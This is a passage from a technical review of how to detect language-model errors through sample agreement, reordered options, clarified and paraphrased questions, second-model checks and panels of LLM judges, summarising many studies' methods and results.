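Opus 4.7, the largest of the three, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions but was right on 58%, while Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%. The pattern resembles that of GPT-4.1 and mini. But Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, and calls the check exploratory.

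### How training can raise agreement without raising accuracy

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Ding suggests that this post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The effect would resemble lowering the temperature.

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another, where the other three options have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Fifty samples would usually show that the model is less sure of the second answer. If post-training sharpened its probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.1 does, those two probabilities would rise to nearly 1 and about 0.95. The preferred answers would stay the same, and so would their accuracy. But both questions would pass a threshold of 80% agreement,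 and five samples would often be unanimous on both.

Ding's data can't confirm this explanation, because GPT-4.1 and mini differ in more than their post-training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) describe one such comparison in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease. When they reordered the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer. The post-trained version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy.

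This is only one question, and post-training doesn't always make a model consistent. The question comes from Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical questions. Reordering the options changed Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer on 31% of the benchmark's questions and Llama 2 13B Chat's on 61%, although both models are post-trained and about equally accurate.

### Reordered options

On a multiple-choice question, a model may choose an option because of its position. If every sample uses the same order, the repeated choice looks like confidence in the answer. An engineer can expose this bias by shuffling the options for each sample and comparing the text of the chosen options instead of their letters.

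Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. Mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would give 25%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, but the confidence intervals overlap.

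Average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. Ganesh and colleagues compared models from six families on Med-HALT. For the largest model in each family, reordering changed the answer on 31% to 61% of questions, but the standard deviation of accuracy between orders was less than one percentage point. With a new order, a model gained almost exactly as many right answers as it lost.

They then asked whether four common uncertainty scores, computed from a single prompt, track correctness or consistency. An answer counted as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. Across three benchmarks, average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, none of the four scores separated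 right from wrong answers. Most errors on that benchmark were consistent, so a person would need outside information to find them.

The tests compared averages over 16 models, none newer than Llama 3, and an average doesn't show how well a score ranks individual answers. Still, the TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if models repeat misconceptions common in their training data.

### Clarified questions

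Some questions have different answers because they leave something out. The answer to "Who is the president of this country?" depends on the country, so a model that names several people may know all the facts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate this ambiguity from a lack of knowledge:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US."
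2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times.
3. The researchers split the entropy of all the answers as for a deep ensemble, with the clarified questions in place of the models.

The two labels, however, are reversed here. Because the ensemble members are different versions of the input, Hou and colleagues attribute their disagreement (the mutual information) to the prompt and count it as aleatoric uncertainty. They count the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question as epistemic uncertainty.

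Suppose one clarification specifies the US and the other France, and the model always gives one name for the first and another for the second. The total entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from the question. If the question already names the country but the model splits its answers evenly between two people, clarification makes no difference, so the average entropy is 1 bit and all the uncertainty counts as the model's. Hou and colleagues note that this reading assumes input ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

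Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric part of the uncertainty identifies ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer and GPT-4 to write the clarifications. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a data set that labels ambiguity, their method had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. A third method, which varied the worked examples in the prompt and split the uncertainty as in a deep ensemble, scored 0.536, hardly better than chance. Hou and colleagues' method reached 0.898 when it used the data set's own clarifications instead of GPT-4's, so much of the difficulty is in identifying what a question leaves open.

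When a model's answers to clarified versions of a question disagree, that is a reason to ask the user which meaning they intended, but it doesn't show that any of the answers is wrong. Hou and colleagues propose offering the clarifications as a menu.

### Paraphrased questions

A paraphrase adds no information, so the right answer should stay the same, and a change of answer comes from the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore treats sensitivity to small changes in the input as epistemic uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues, because a clarification does add information, so a change of answer after one can come from the question.

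Paraphrases can expose errors that repeated samples miss. Suppose the wording of a question leads a model to a wrong answer in 95% of samples, but with other wordings it gives that answer only half the time on average. Five samples with the original wording would all give that wrong answer 77% of the time. If four of the five samples each used a different paraphrase instead, all five would give it only about 6% of the time.

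Sensitivity to wording can also cause false alarms when the original answer is right. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study questions that a model answers correctly until someone rephrases them, and train another model to write paraphrases that cause such failures. These paraphrases are useful for stress tests and as training data. They would be less suitable for flagging errors, because each successful paraphrase produces a disagreement about a question the model originally answered correctly.

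*Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025) used a language model to write 15 variants of each of 179 questions and took a majority vote over the answers. According to the paper, a variant may depart from the question's original intent, and asking for more variants can produce duplicates.

SPUQ, one of the methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, reduces this problem by giving less weight to paraphrases that are less similar to the original question:

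confidence = Σ (answer similarity × question similarity) / Σ question similarity

Suppose three paraphrases each have a similarity of 0.9 to the original question and lead to the same answer, while a fourth has a similarity of only 0.3 and leads to a completely different one. Weighting each answer by its paraphrase's similarity gives a confidence of 2.7/3.0 = 0.90, compared with 0.75 if all four counted equally. But this works only if the similarity measure gives low scores to paraphrases that change the question's meaning. "Which drug is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which drug is unsafe in pregnancy?" have almost the same wording but need different answers.

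Ganesh and colleagues found that, in systems that look up documents before answering, different wordings of a prompt often retrieved different documents. Retrieval made the models more accurate overall, but many errors that they had repeated with every wording became inconsistent. That makes the system less predictable for its users, though an inconsistent error is easier to flag.

The measured benefit of paraphrasing for error detection varies by task. With GPT-3.5 and 200 questions per data set, Hou and colleagues reported these AUROCs:

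| Method | Factual questions (Natural Questions) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy, one prompt | 0.638 | 0.882 |
| Five sets of examples in the prompt | 0.697 | 0.883 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.723 | 0.897 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.704 | 0.581 |

Paraphrasing clearly outperformed semantic entropy on factual questions, but its gain in mathematics is too small to mean much with 200 questions. Even the gain on factual questions doesn't show that paraphrasing is better for the same amount of computation, because sampling ten answers for every paraphrase takes several times as much computation as sampling ten for one prompt.

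Wang and Zhang fixed the number of answers at five. Plain sampling methods drew all five from the original question, while paraphrase methods used the original and four rewrites. They tested 24 methods of various kinds on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. No method was consistently best, but methods that combined several signals, such as agreement between samples and the model's own stated confidence, did well in most settings. Even with five answers each, paraphrasing takes somewhat more computation than plain sampling because the four paraphrases also have to be written.

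## Does a second language model catch errors that the first one repeats?

Llama 3 70B was asked ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, answered Chris Rea all ten times. Llama's wrong answer looks reliable if we only compare its own samples, but comparing them with Mixtral's answers exposes the error.

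In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector could find errors using only one model's samples. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the similarities between ten sampled answers. The best existing untrained formulas did almost as well, so a better formula would probably gain little. Adding a second model's answers clearly improved the trained network, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already argued in *SAC3* (2023) that self-consistency misses some errors, and had added a check against another model.

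### Comparing the answers of five models

Hamidieh and colleagues compare the meanings of answers from several models:

1. Sample a few answers from the model to be checked and from each of the other models.
2. Compute W, the average similarity between the checked model's own answers.
3. Compute B, the average similarity between the checked model's answers and the other models' answers.
4. Combine the two:

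aleatoric part = 1 − W

epistemic part = W − B

total = (1 − W) + (W − B) = 1 − B

W cancels out, so the total is how much the checked model's answers differ from the other models' answers. To measure similarity, a small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists.

Here are four cases for a question about Australia's capital, if two answers count as 1 when they match and 0 when they don't:

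| Checked model | Other models | W | B | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Canberra | Always Sydney | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Sydney, half Canberra | Half Sydney, half Canberra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row shows a confident error that repeated sampling does not detect. The second shows a false alarm with the same scores as the first, and the third shows an error that the models share, which no comparison between them can reveal.

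Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They used 100 prompts from each of ten tasks: seven question-answering data sets, school mathematics, German-to-English translation and summarization. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed the total from two answers per model and compared it with the variation in ten answers from the checked model alone.

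Averaged over all models and tasks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of about 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the checked model's own variation. The epistemic part alone reached only 0.59. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents (0.73 against 0.58). The gains on translation and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, were also large but are much less certain, because each model made only three to nine errors, too few for a precise AUROC.

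The total also helped a system decide when to abstain. The models answered about 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Withholding the fifth of answers with the highest scores raised accuracy to 69.2% when the total was the score and to 66.2% when the model's own variation was. The total had a better area under the risk-coverage curve on all ten tasks, but on TruthfulQA, using it to withhold a fifth of the answers gave accuracy two percentage points lower than using the model's own variation.

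Hamidieh and colleagues then pooled the tasks and sorted the answers by how much the checked model's samples varied. The epistemic part separated wrong answers from right ones best in the third with the least variation. Even among the most consistent 5% of answers, it was significantly higher for the wrong ones. It separated them less well as variation increased, because right answers then also tended to differ from other models' answers.

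The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, which looks like uncertainty. The method also works better when the models tend to get the same questions right. Across data sets, the AUROC of the epistemic part correlated with this overlap at 0.72. When the models get different questions right, a right answer is often compared with several wrong ones, as in the second row of the table.

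In a test on trivia questions, generating ten answers on one graphics processor took 244 seconds with one model and 392 seconds with five models giving two answers each, mainly because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors, the ensemble took about 78 seconds. Taking more samples from one model didn't close the gap in AUROC. Twenty answers from Mistral 7B gave 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. But the AUROCs in this comparison don't match the main results for the same settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

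### Reading the first model's answer

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana instead have the second model read the question and the first model's answer in a single pass. A language model that reads a text produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position, so one pass shows how likely it finds each token of the answer. They compute two scores from these distributions:

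cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

cross-model entropy = (1/T) Σ Hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ is the probability the second model gives the answer's token at position t, and Hₜ is the entropy of the second model's full distribution at that position. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. If the second model gave both tokens a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

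Suppose the second model gives option B a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each. The perplexity is 1.03 if the first model chose B and 100 if it chose D. The entropy is 0.24 bits in both cases, because for a one-token answer it depends only on the question. On such questions, cross-model entropy therefore measures only how unsure the second model is, not whether it disagrees with the first.

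Gorbett and Jana formed up to 15 pairs from seven models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. The table compares more methods, using only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points. For TriviaQA, the models answered trivia questions with and without a supporting passage.

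| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 | None |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 | Second model reads the answer |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 | Second model reads the answer |
| Whether the two models' answers differ | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 | Second model writes an answer |
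| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 | First model writes ten more answers |

Checking whether the two answers differ did better than either reading score on every benchmark, and far better in mathematics. Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct did worst on three of the four benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53.

Reading an answer takes less computation than writing one because a model can read all the tokens at once but must write them one after another. The difference almost disappears on MMLU, where an answer is one token, because the pass that produces the cross-model perplexity also shows which option the second model prefers. In mathematics, solutions can have up to 256 tokens, so the second model can take up to 256 steps to write its own after reading the question.

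Having the second model read a solution probably works poorly in mathematics because the final number in a wrong solution often follows from the faulty steps before it. When the second model solves the problem itself, it doesn't see those steps. Scoring only the final number, rather than the whole solution, lowered the mean AUROC across eight pairs from 0.663 to 0.618.

### Greater skill or different errors?

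If a second model were always right, comparing answers would be the same as checking them against an answer key. Suppose the second model never repeats the first model's wrong answers, and let a be the share of the first model's right answers that it also gets right. A difference in answers then flags every error and a share 1 − a of the right answers, so

AUROC = a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

With a at 90%, the AUROC is 0.95. Sorting Gorbett and Jana's pairs by the second model shows how much its accuracy matters:

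| Second model | Accuracy, GSM8K | AUROC, comparing answers | Accuracy, MMLU | AUROC, cross-model perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0.96 | 72% | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 84% | 0.94 | 56% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 0.86 | 62% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 0.84 | 43% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24% | 0.74 | 42% | 0.57 |

These are averages over one to six pairs each, and the second models did not all check the same first models. But the pattern also holds when the first model stays the same. On MMLU, the AUROC for answers from Qwen2.5 0.5B was 0.84 when Qwen2.5 7B checked them, 0.75 with Llama 3 8B and 0.58 with Llama 3.2 1B.

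Gorbett and Jana nevertheless conclude that, on MMLU, the second model doesn't need to be more capable than the first, and that models from different families are useful because they make different confident errors. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the AUROC of cross-model perplexity and the capability gap (the second model's accuracy minus the first's). That figure leaves out the two pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, and including them raises it to about 0.32.

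The accuracy gap between the two models is also a poor measure of the second model's skill, because it can be large when both models are bad. Gemma 3 270M did no better than guessing, and Llama 3.2 1B was 19 points more accurate but still wrong on most questions. Across all 15 pairs, the rank correlation between the AUROC and the second model's own accuracy is about 0.72.

The other evidence is that pairs of similar size did well, but in five of the six such pairs on MMLU, the second model was 5 to 16 points more accurate. In the sixth, OLMo 3 7B read answers from Mistral 7B, and each model was right on 56% of the questions. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.58 for this pair, compared with 0.72 for Mistral's own entropy. It also did worse than the first model's own entropy in all four other pairs whose accuracies were within five points of each other.

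The worst of these results came when Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage. Mistral's accuracy was 64% and Qwen's was 65%, and the AUROC was 0.42, below chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to knowledge gaps that the two models share, but shared gaps alone would only bring the AUROC towards 0.5. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an even lower AUROC, 0.30, so the way Mistral words its answers may also have contributed.

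On TriviaQA with a passage, Gorbett and Jana found that a larger capability gap between the two models helped, with a correlation of 0.63, but they found no significant relation in mathematics. None of their second models was less accurate than the model it checked.

How well a second model catches errors depends on the models' skill, but it also depends on the kinds of errors the first model makes. Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B were equally accurate on MMLU, but with Qwen2.5 7B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.71 for Mistral's answers and 0.90 for OLMo's.

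Hamidieh and colleagues tested weaker second models. On TriviaQA, comparing answers with those of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection even for Qwen2.5 32B. In mathematics, the same comparison lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the five models on that task, from 0.73 to 0.63. Xue and colleagues found that a weaker second model worked best when they consulted it on only some questions rather than letting it decide every case.

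If the second model is more accurate, a system that already has its answer could use that answer. Having the second model read the first model's answer is more useful for deciding which questions the second model should answer in full. Gorbett and Jana tested this use by sending more and more questions to the second model, in order of disagreement, and averaging the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this closed. Random selection would score 0.50. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 and the first model's own entropy scored 0.55, again excluding pairs with nearly equal accuracy.

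When two models disagree, the less accurate one is sometimes right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) looked at disagreements between GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash in which one of them was right. Gemini was right more often on every data set, but GPT 5.4 was right in a "non-trivial percentage" of cases, and always taking Gemini's answer would get those cases wrong.

### When to consult the second model

Consulting a large second model on every question can take far more computation than the first model's answers did. Xue and colleagues therefore use it only when the first model's consistency is middling:

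1. Sample ten answers from the first model and compute their average difference in meaning.
2. If the difference is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, flag it.
3. Otherwise, sample ten answers from the second model and flag the first model's answer if the two sets differ too much.

The extra computation, relative to checking self-consistency alone, is roughly

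p × (size of the second model) / (size of the first model)

where p is the share of questions that reach step 3. A model with 70 billion parameters that checks one with 7 billion adds ten times the original computation if p is 1, and four times if p is 0.4. Mixtral 8x7B was a good second model on a small budget because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three question-answering data sets. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the maximum gain in AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10. Consulting the second model on 40% to 49% of the questions achieved 70% of that gain, and consulting it on 72% to 87% achieved 95%. Consulting it selectively therefore reduces computation only modestly if a team wants nearly the full gain. The method also requires labels, because the researchers set its thresholds using 400 labelled answers.

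Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule skips the second model for exactly the answers that most need checking. For example, on the song question, Llama's ten answers differed by only 0.18 on average, so with a lower threshold of 0.2, the rule would accept "Elkie Brooks" without checking Mixtral's answers.

In the five-sample test by Arana and colleagues, checking the 99 split cases with a second model could clear some of the 38 false alarms. Checking the 421 unanimous cases could expose some of the 40 repeated errors, but would take more than four times as many checks. If the second model disagreed with 60% of the repeated errors and 10% of the 381 unanimous answers that were right, it would catch 24 errors and raise 38 new false alarms.

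Checking consistent answers with a second model is more worthwhile when more of them are wrong. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to the science questions in Ding's audit were wrong, so checking them would expose many more errors per consultation. Models also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can otherwise answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of the wrong answers to such questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

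Hamidieh and colleagues showed that their score separates right answers from wrong ones well when the answers are consistent, but they did not compare the two rules on the same budget. A team with labelled examples could test both on its own questions. If even a few undetected errors would be serious, consulting the second model on consistent answers is probably worth the extra false alarms.

### Newer models and longer outputs

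Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Comparing them with other models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude, which is still little better than chance (0.5).

On some tasks, newer models may agree too much for disagreement between them to reveal errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78. Their majority label agreed with the human reference at only 0.57, so the models shared many of the mismatches. Some of these mismatches may be defensible readings, since the human raters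 had agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before they settled their differences. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and newer Claude models sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer.

Longer outputs are harder to compare. Two language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps, can search different websites in a different order and both reach the right result, so treating differences between their steps as signs of error would cause false alarms. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead uses a small verifier model to find the step that went wrong in a single run.

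A warning during an agent's run would save the most computation, but signals from a single agent seem to come late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested scores based on stated confidence, token probabilities and consistency on research tasks with five models. In runs of at least 11 steps, all the scores predicted failure poorly until the agent was 80% to 90% of the way through. Comparing two agents' final answers would give no earlier warning and would require a second complete run.

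## When does a split among language-model judges mean that an evaluation is unreliable?

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In a judge panel, several models grade the same answer and a rule combines their verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing a single large judge, which at the time was usually GPT-4, with a panel, partly because models tend to favour their own answers. The panel had three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), which voted on whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer.

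The panel's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also scored higher than GPT-4 on two other data sets, at less than a seventh of the price. But it scored at most 0.014 higher than its best member on two of the three data sets, and lower on the other. GPT-4's score rose to 0.73 when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink. Verga and colleagues measured how well the combined verdicts matched human grades, but did not test whether a split among the judges indicates a wrong verdict.

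### Three causes of a split

Judges can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as overlooking that a password has ten characters when the user asked for eight. They can also disagree on questions that people would disagree on too, such as which of two poems is better. Or a judge's verdict may be unstable, changing if the two answers swap places or someone rewords the rubric (the grading instructions).

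The right response to a split depends on its cause. If a judge made a mistake, a person or a stronger model can correct it. If people also disagree, there may be no single correct verdict, and reporting how opinions divide is more informative. If the verdicts are unstable, the evaluation needs more judgments, with the answers shown in both orders.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this instability in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the task. At that rate, two runs of one judge would contradict each other almost a quarter of the time, so some splits on a panel are noise. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning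 altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

These rates are probably higher than usual because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. GPT-4o-mini also preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. However, GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so it may have preferred its own writing.

### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI data set. Each judge decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Every pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

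The judges were wrong on 32% of the pairs on average, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Two typical judges would both be wrong on 11% of the pairs if their errors were independent, but with this correlation they are both wrong on about 19%.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose share of wrong votes would vary as much as the panel's does. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If this score has variance v for every judge and any two judges' scores have correlation φ, the share of k judges that are wrong has variance

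v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula assumes that all judges have the same error rate and the same correlation with each other. A second method, which allows the correlations to differ, gave 2.16 effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes for 32 judges on the three data sets that Kohli used.

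Choosing one judge from each of the seven families didn't help in Kohli's test, where it gave 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step gave 1.94. The full panel was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On the other two data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although finding that member requires labelled examples.

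The next table shows how often the most common verdict was wrong for each split on MNLI. The last column gives the error rate that Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

| Votes | Pairs | Verdict wrong | Wrong if judges were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–0 | 319 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 37% | 0.9% |
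| 6–3 | 144 | 35% | 5.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 53% | 28% |
| Split over all three labels | 111 | 46% | about 15% |

Disagreement is clearly related to error, and from these counts, the entropy of the votes predicts the panel's errors with an AUROC of about 0.72. Flagging every split for human review would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but a person would have to review 681 of the 1,000 pairs, including 430 that the panel had judged correctly.

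When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. The judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

### Do judges split where people do?

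The way a panel of judges splits is a poor guide to how people would split, especially on ambiguous items. On MNLI, Kohli found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between the entropy of the judges' votes and the entropy of the human labels. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the judges' label shares and the human ones averaged 0.19 on the third of pairs with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most.

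This ambiguity also affects what counts as an error. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs. Of these, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and 22 had no label that half the annotators supported. Some of the judges' verdicts on these pairs are defensible minority readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation between judges, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 clearest pairs.

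Li and colleagues avoid choosing one correct label and compare the panel's label shares with the human ones directly. They ask how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human shares as closely as the panel does, measured by squared error. Suppose people choose three labels 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With m random human labels, the expected squared error is

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

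A panel that votes unanimously for the first label has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Since 0.54/0.26 is about 2.1, this panel is about as accurate as two human labels, however many judges it has. The 32 judges were on average as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per item in the three data sets. To learn how people divide over an item, a team would on average get more information from four or five people than from all 32 models.

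Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two strong but redundant members with individually weaker ones. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the members deviated from the human labels in more varied ways. Choosing the replacements requires human labels, because it involves comparing the accuracy of candidate panels.

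A split can also reveal a badly constructed test item. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models respond. Four language-model judges, one from each model's developer, decided whether each response handled the missing information appropriately. The judges were unanimous on 88% of responses where the deletion had made the question impossible to answer safely, but on only 56% where the task was administrative or a request to rewrite text, because the grading criterion hardly applied to those tasks.

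More agreement didn't mean better verdicts, though. Three clinicians, including Afrasyab, graded 50 of the responses. The judges approved more responses than the clinicians' majority did, by 27 percentage points where information was really missing and by 14 where the question was still answerable. So the judges agreed with each other most where they were most lenient relative to the clinicians. Of the 31 responses that all four judges approved, the stricter of the two independent clinicians approved 74% and the other 84%. Some of this disagreement reflects human variation, since these two clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the 50 responses.

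### A score for wrong verdicts that votes don't reveal

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a label-free score that is meant to catch wrong verdicts even when judges agree. They call it Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR). It applies to choices between two answers, A and B, and uses the probability that each judge gives to A:

1. On half of the items, fit a statistical model of the judges. It estimates how closely each judge follows the panel's common preference, how much it leans towards A, and how much swapping the answers or changing the rubric shifts its probabilities.
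2. For each new item, predict every judge's probability from the other judges' responses.
3. Compute the pooled uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average predicted probability.
4. Compute the mismatch, which is high when judges' actual probabilities differ from the predicted ones. It also rises when the judges themselves are unsure.
5. Compute the sensitivity, which is how far the estimated effects of a swap or a new rubric would move the predictions.
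6. Convert each result to a percentile among unlabelled reference items, and combine the percentiles u, c and s:

SCUR = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))^(1/3)

In one example, every judge on the panel preferred answer A, but the human preferred B. The uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but almost no reference item had a higher sensitivity. The combined score was 0.97, so the item would go to a person despite the unanimous vote.

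The sensitivity is based on estimated effects that are the same for every item, not directly on whether the verdict on a particular item changed after a swap. These effects move a prediction near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. If a swap adds 1 to the log-odds, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but 0.95 rises only to 0.98. The sensitivity therefore partly repeats the information in the pooled uncertainty.

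The next table compares SCUR with two simpler scores, the judges' vote entropy and their predictive entropy. The last two columns give the error rate among the lowest-scoring half of the items.

| Benchmark | AUROC, vote entropy | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, SCUR | Errors in safest half, predictive entropy | Errors in safest half, SCUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 22.9% | 19.5% |
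| HaluEval (false content) | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 | 19.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR had the highest AUROC on all five benchmarks, but the two smallest had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are imprecise. On the three large benchmarks, most of the improvement over vote entropy came from averaging the judges' probabilities instead of counting their votes, which predictive entropy does with one line of arithmetic. SCUR's AUROC was higher than predictive entropy's by 0.022 on Chatbot Arena, 0.004 on HaluEval and 0.007 on MMLU.

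SCUR also used more information than the simpler scores on some benchmarks. The simpler scores used only each judge's response to the original prompt. On Chatbot Arena, SCUR added responses with the answers swapped, and on LLMBar and LLMEval² it used six responses per judge, or 30 per item. Its AUROC gains were smallest on HaluEval and MMLU, where it used no extra responses. A fairer comparison would compute the simpler scores from probabilities averaged over all the responses that SCUR receives.

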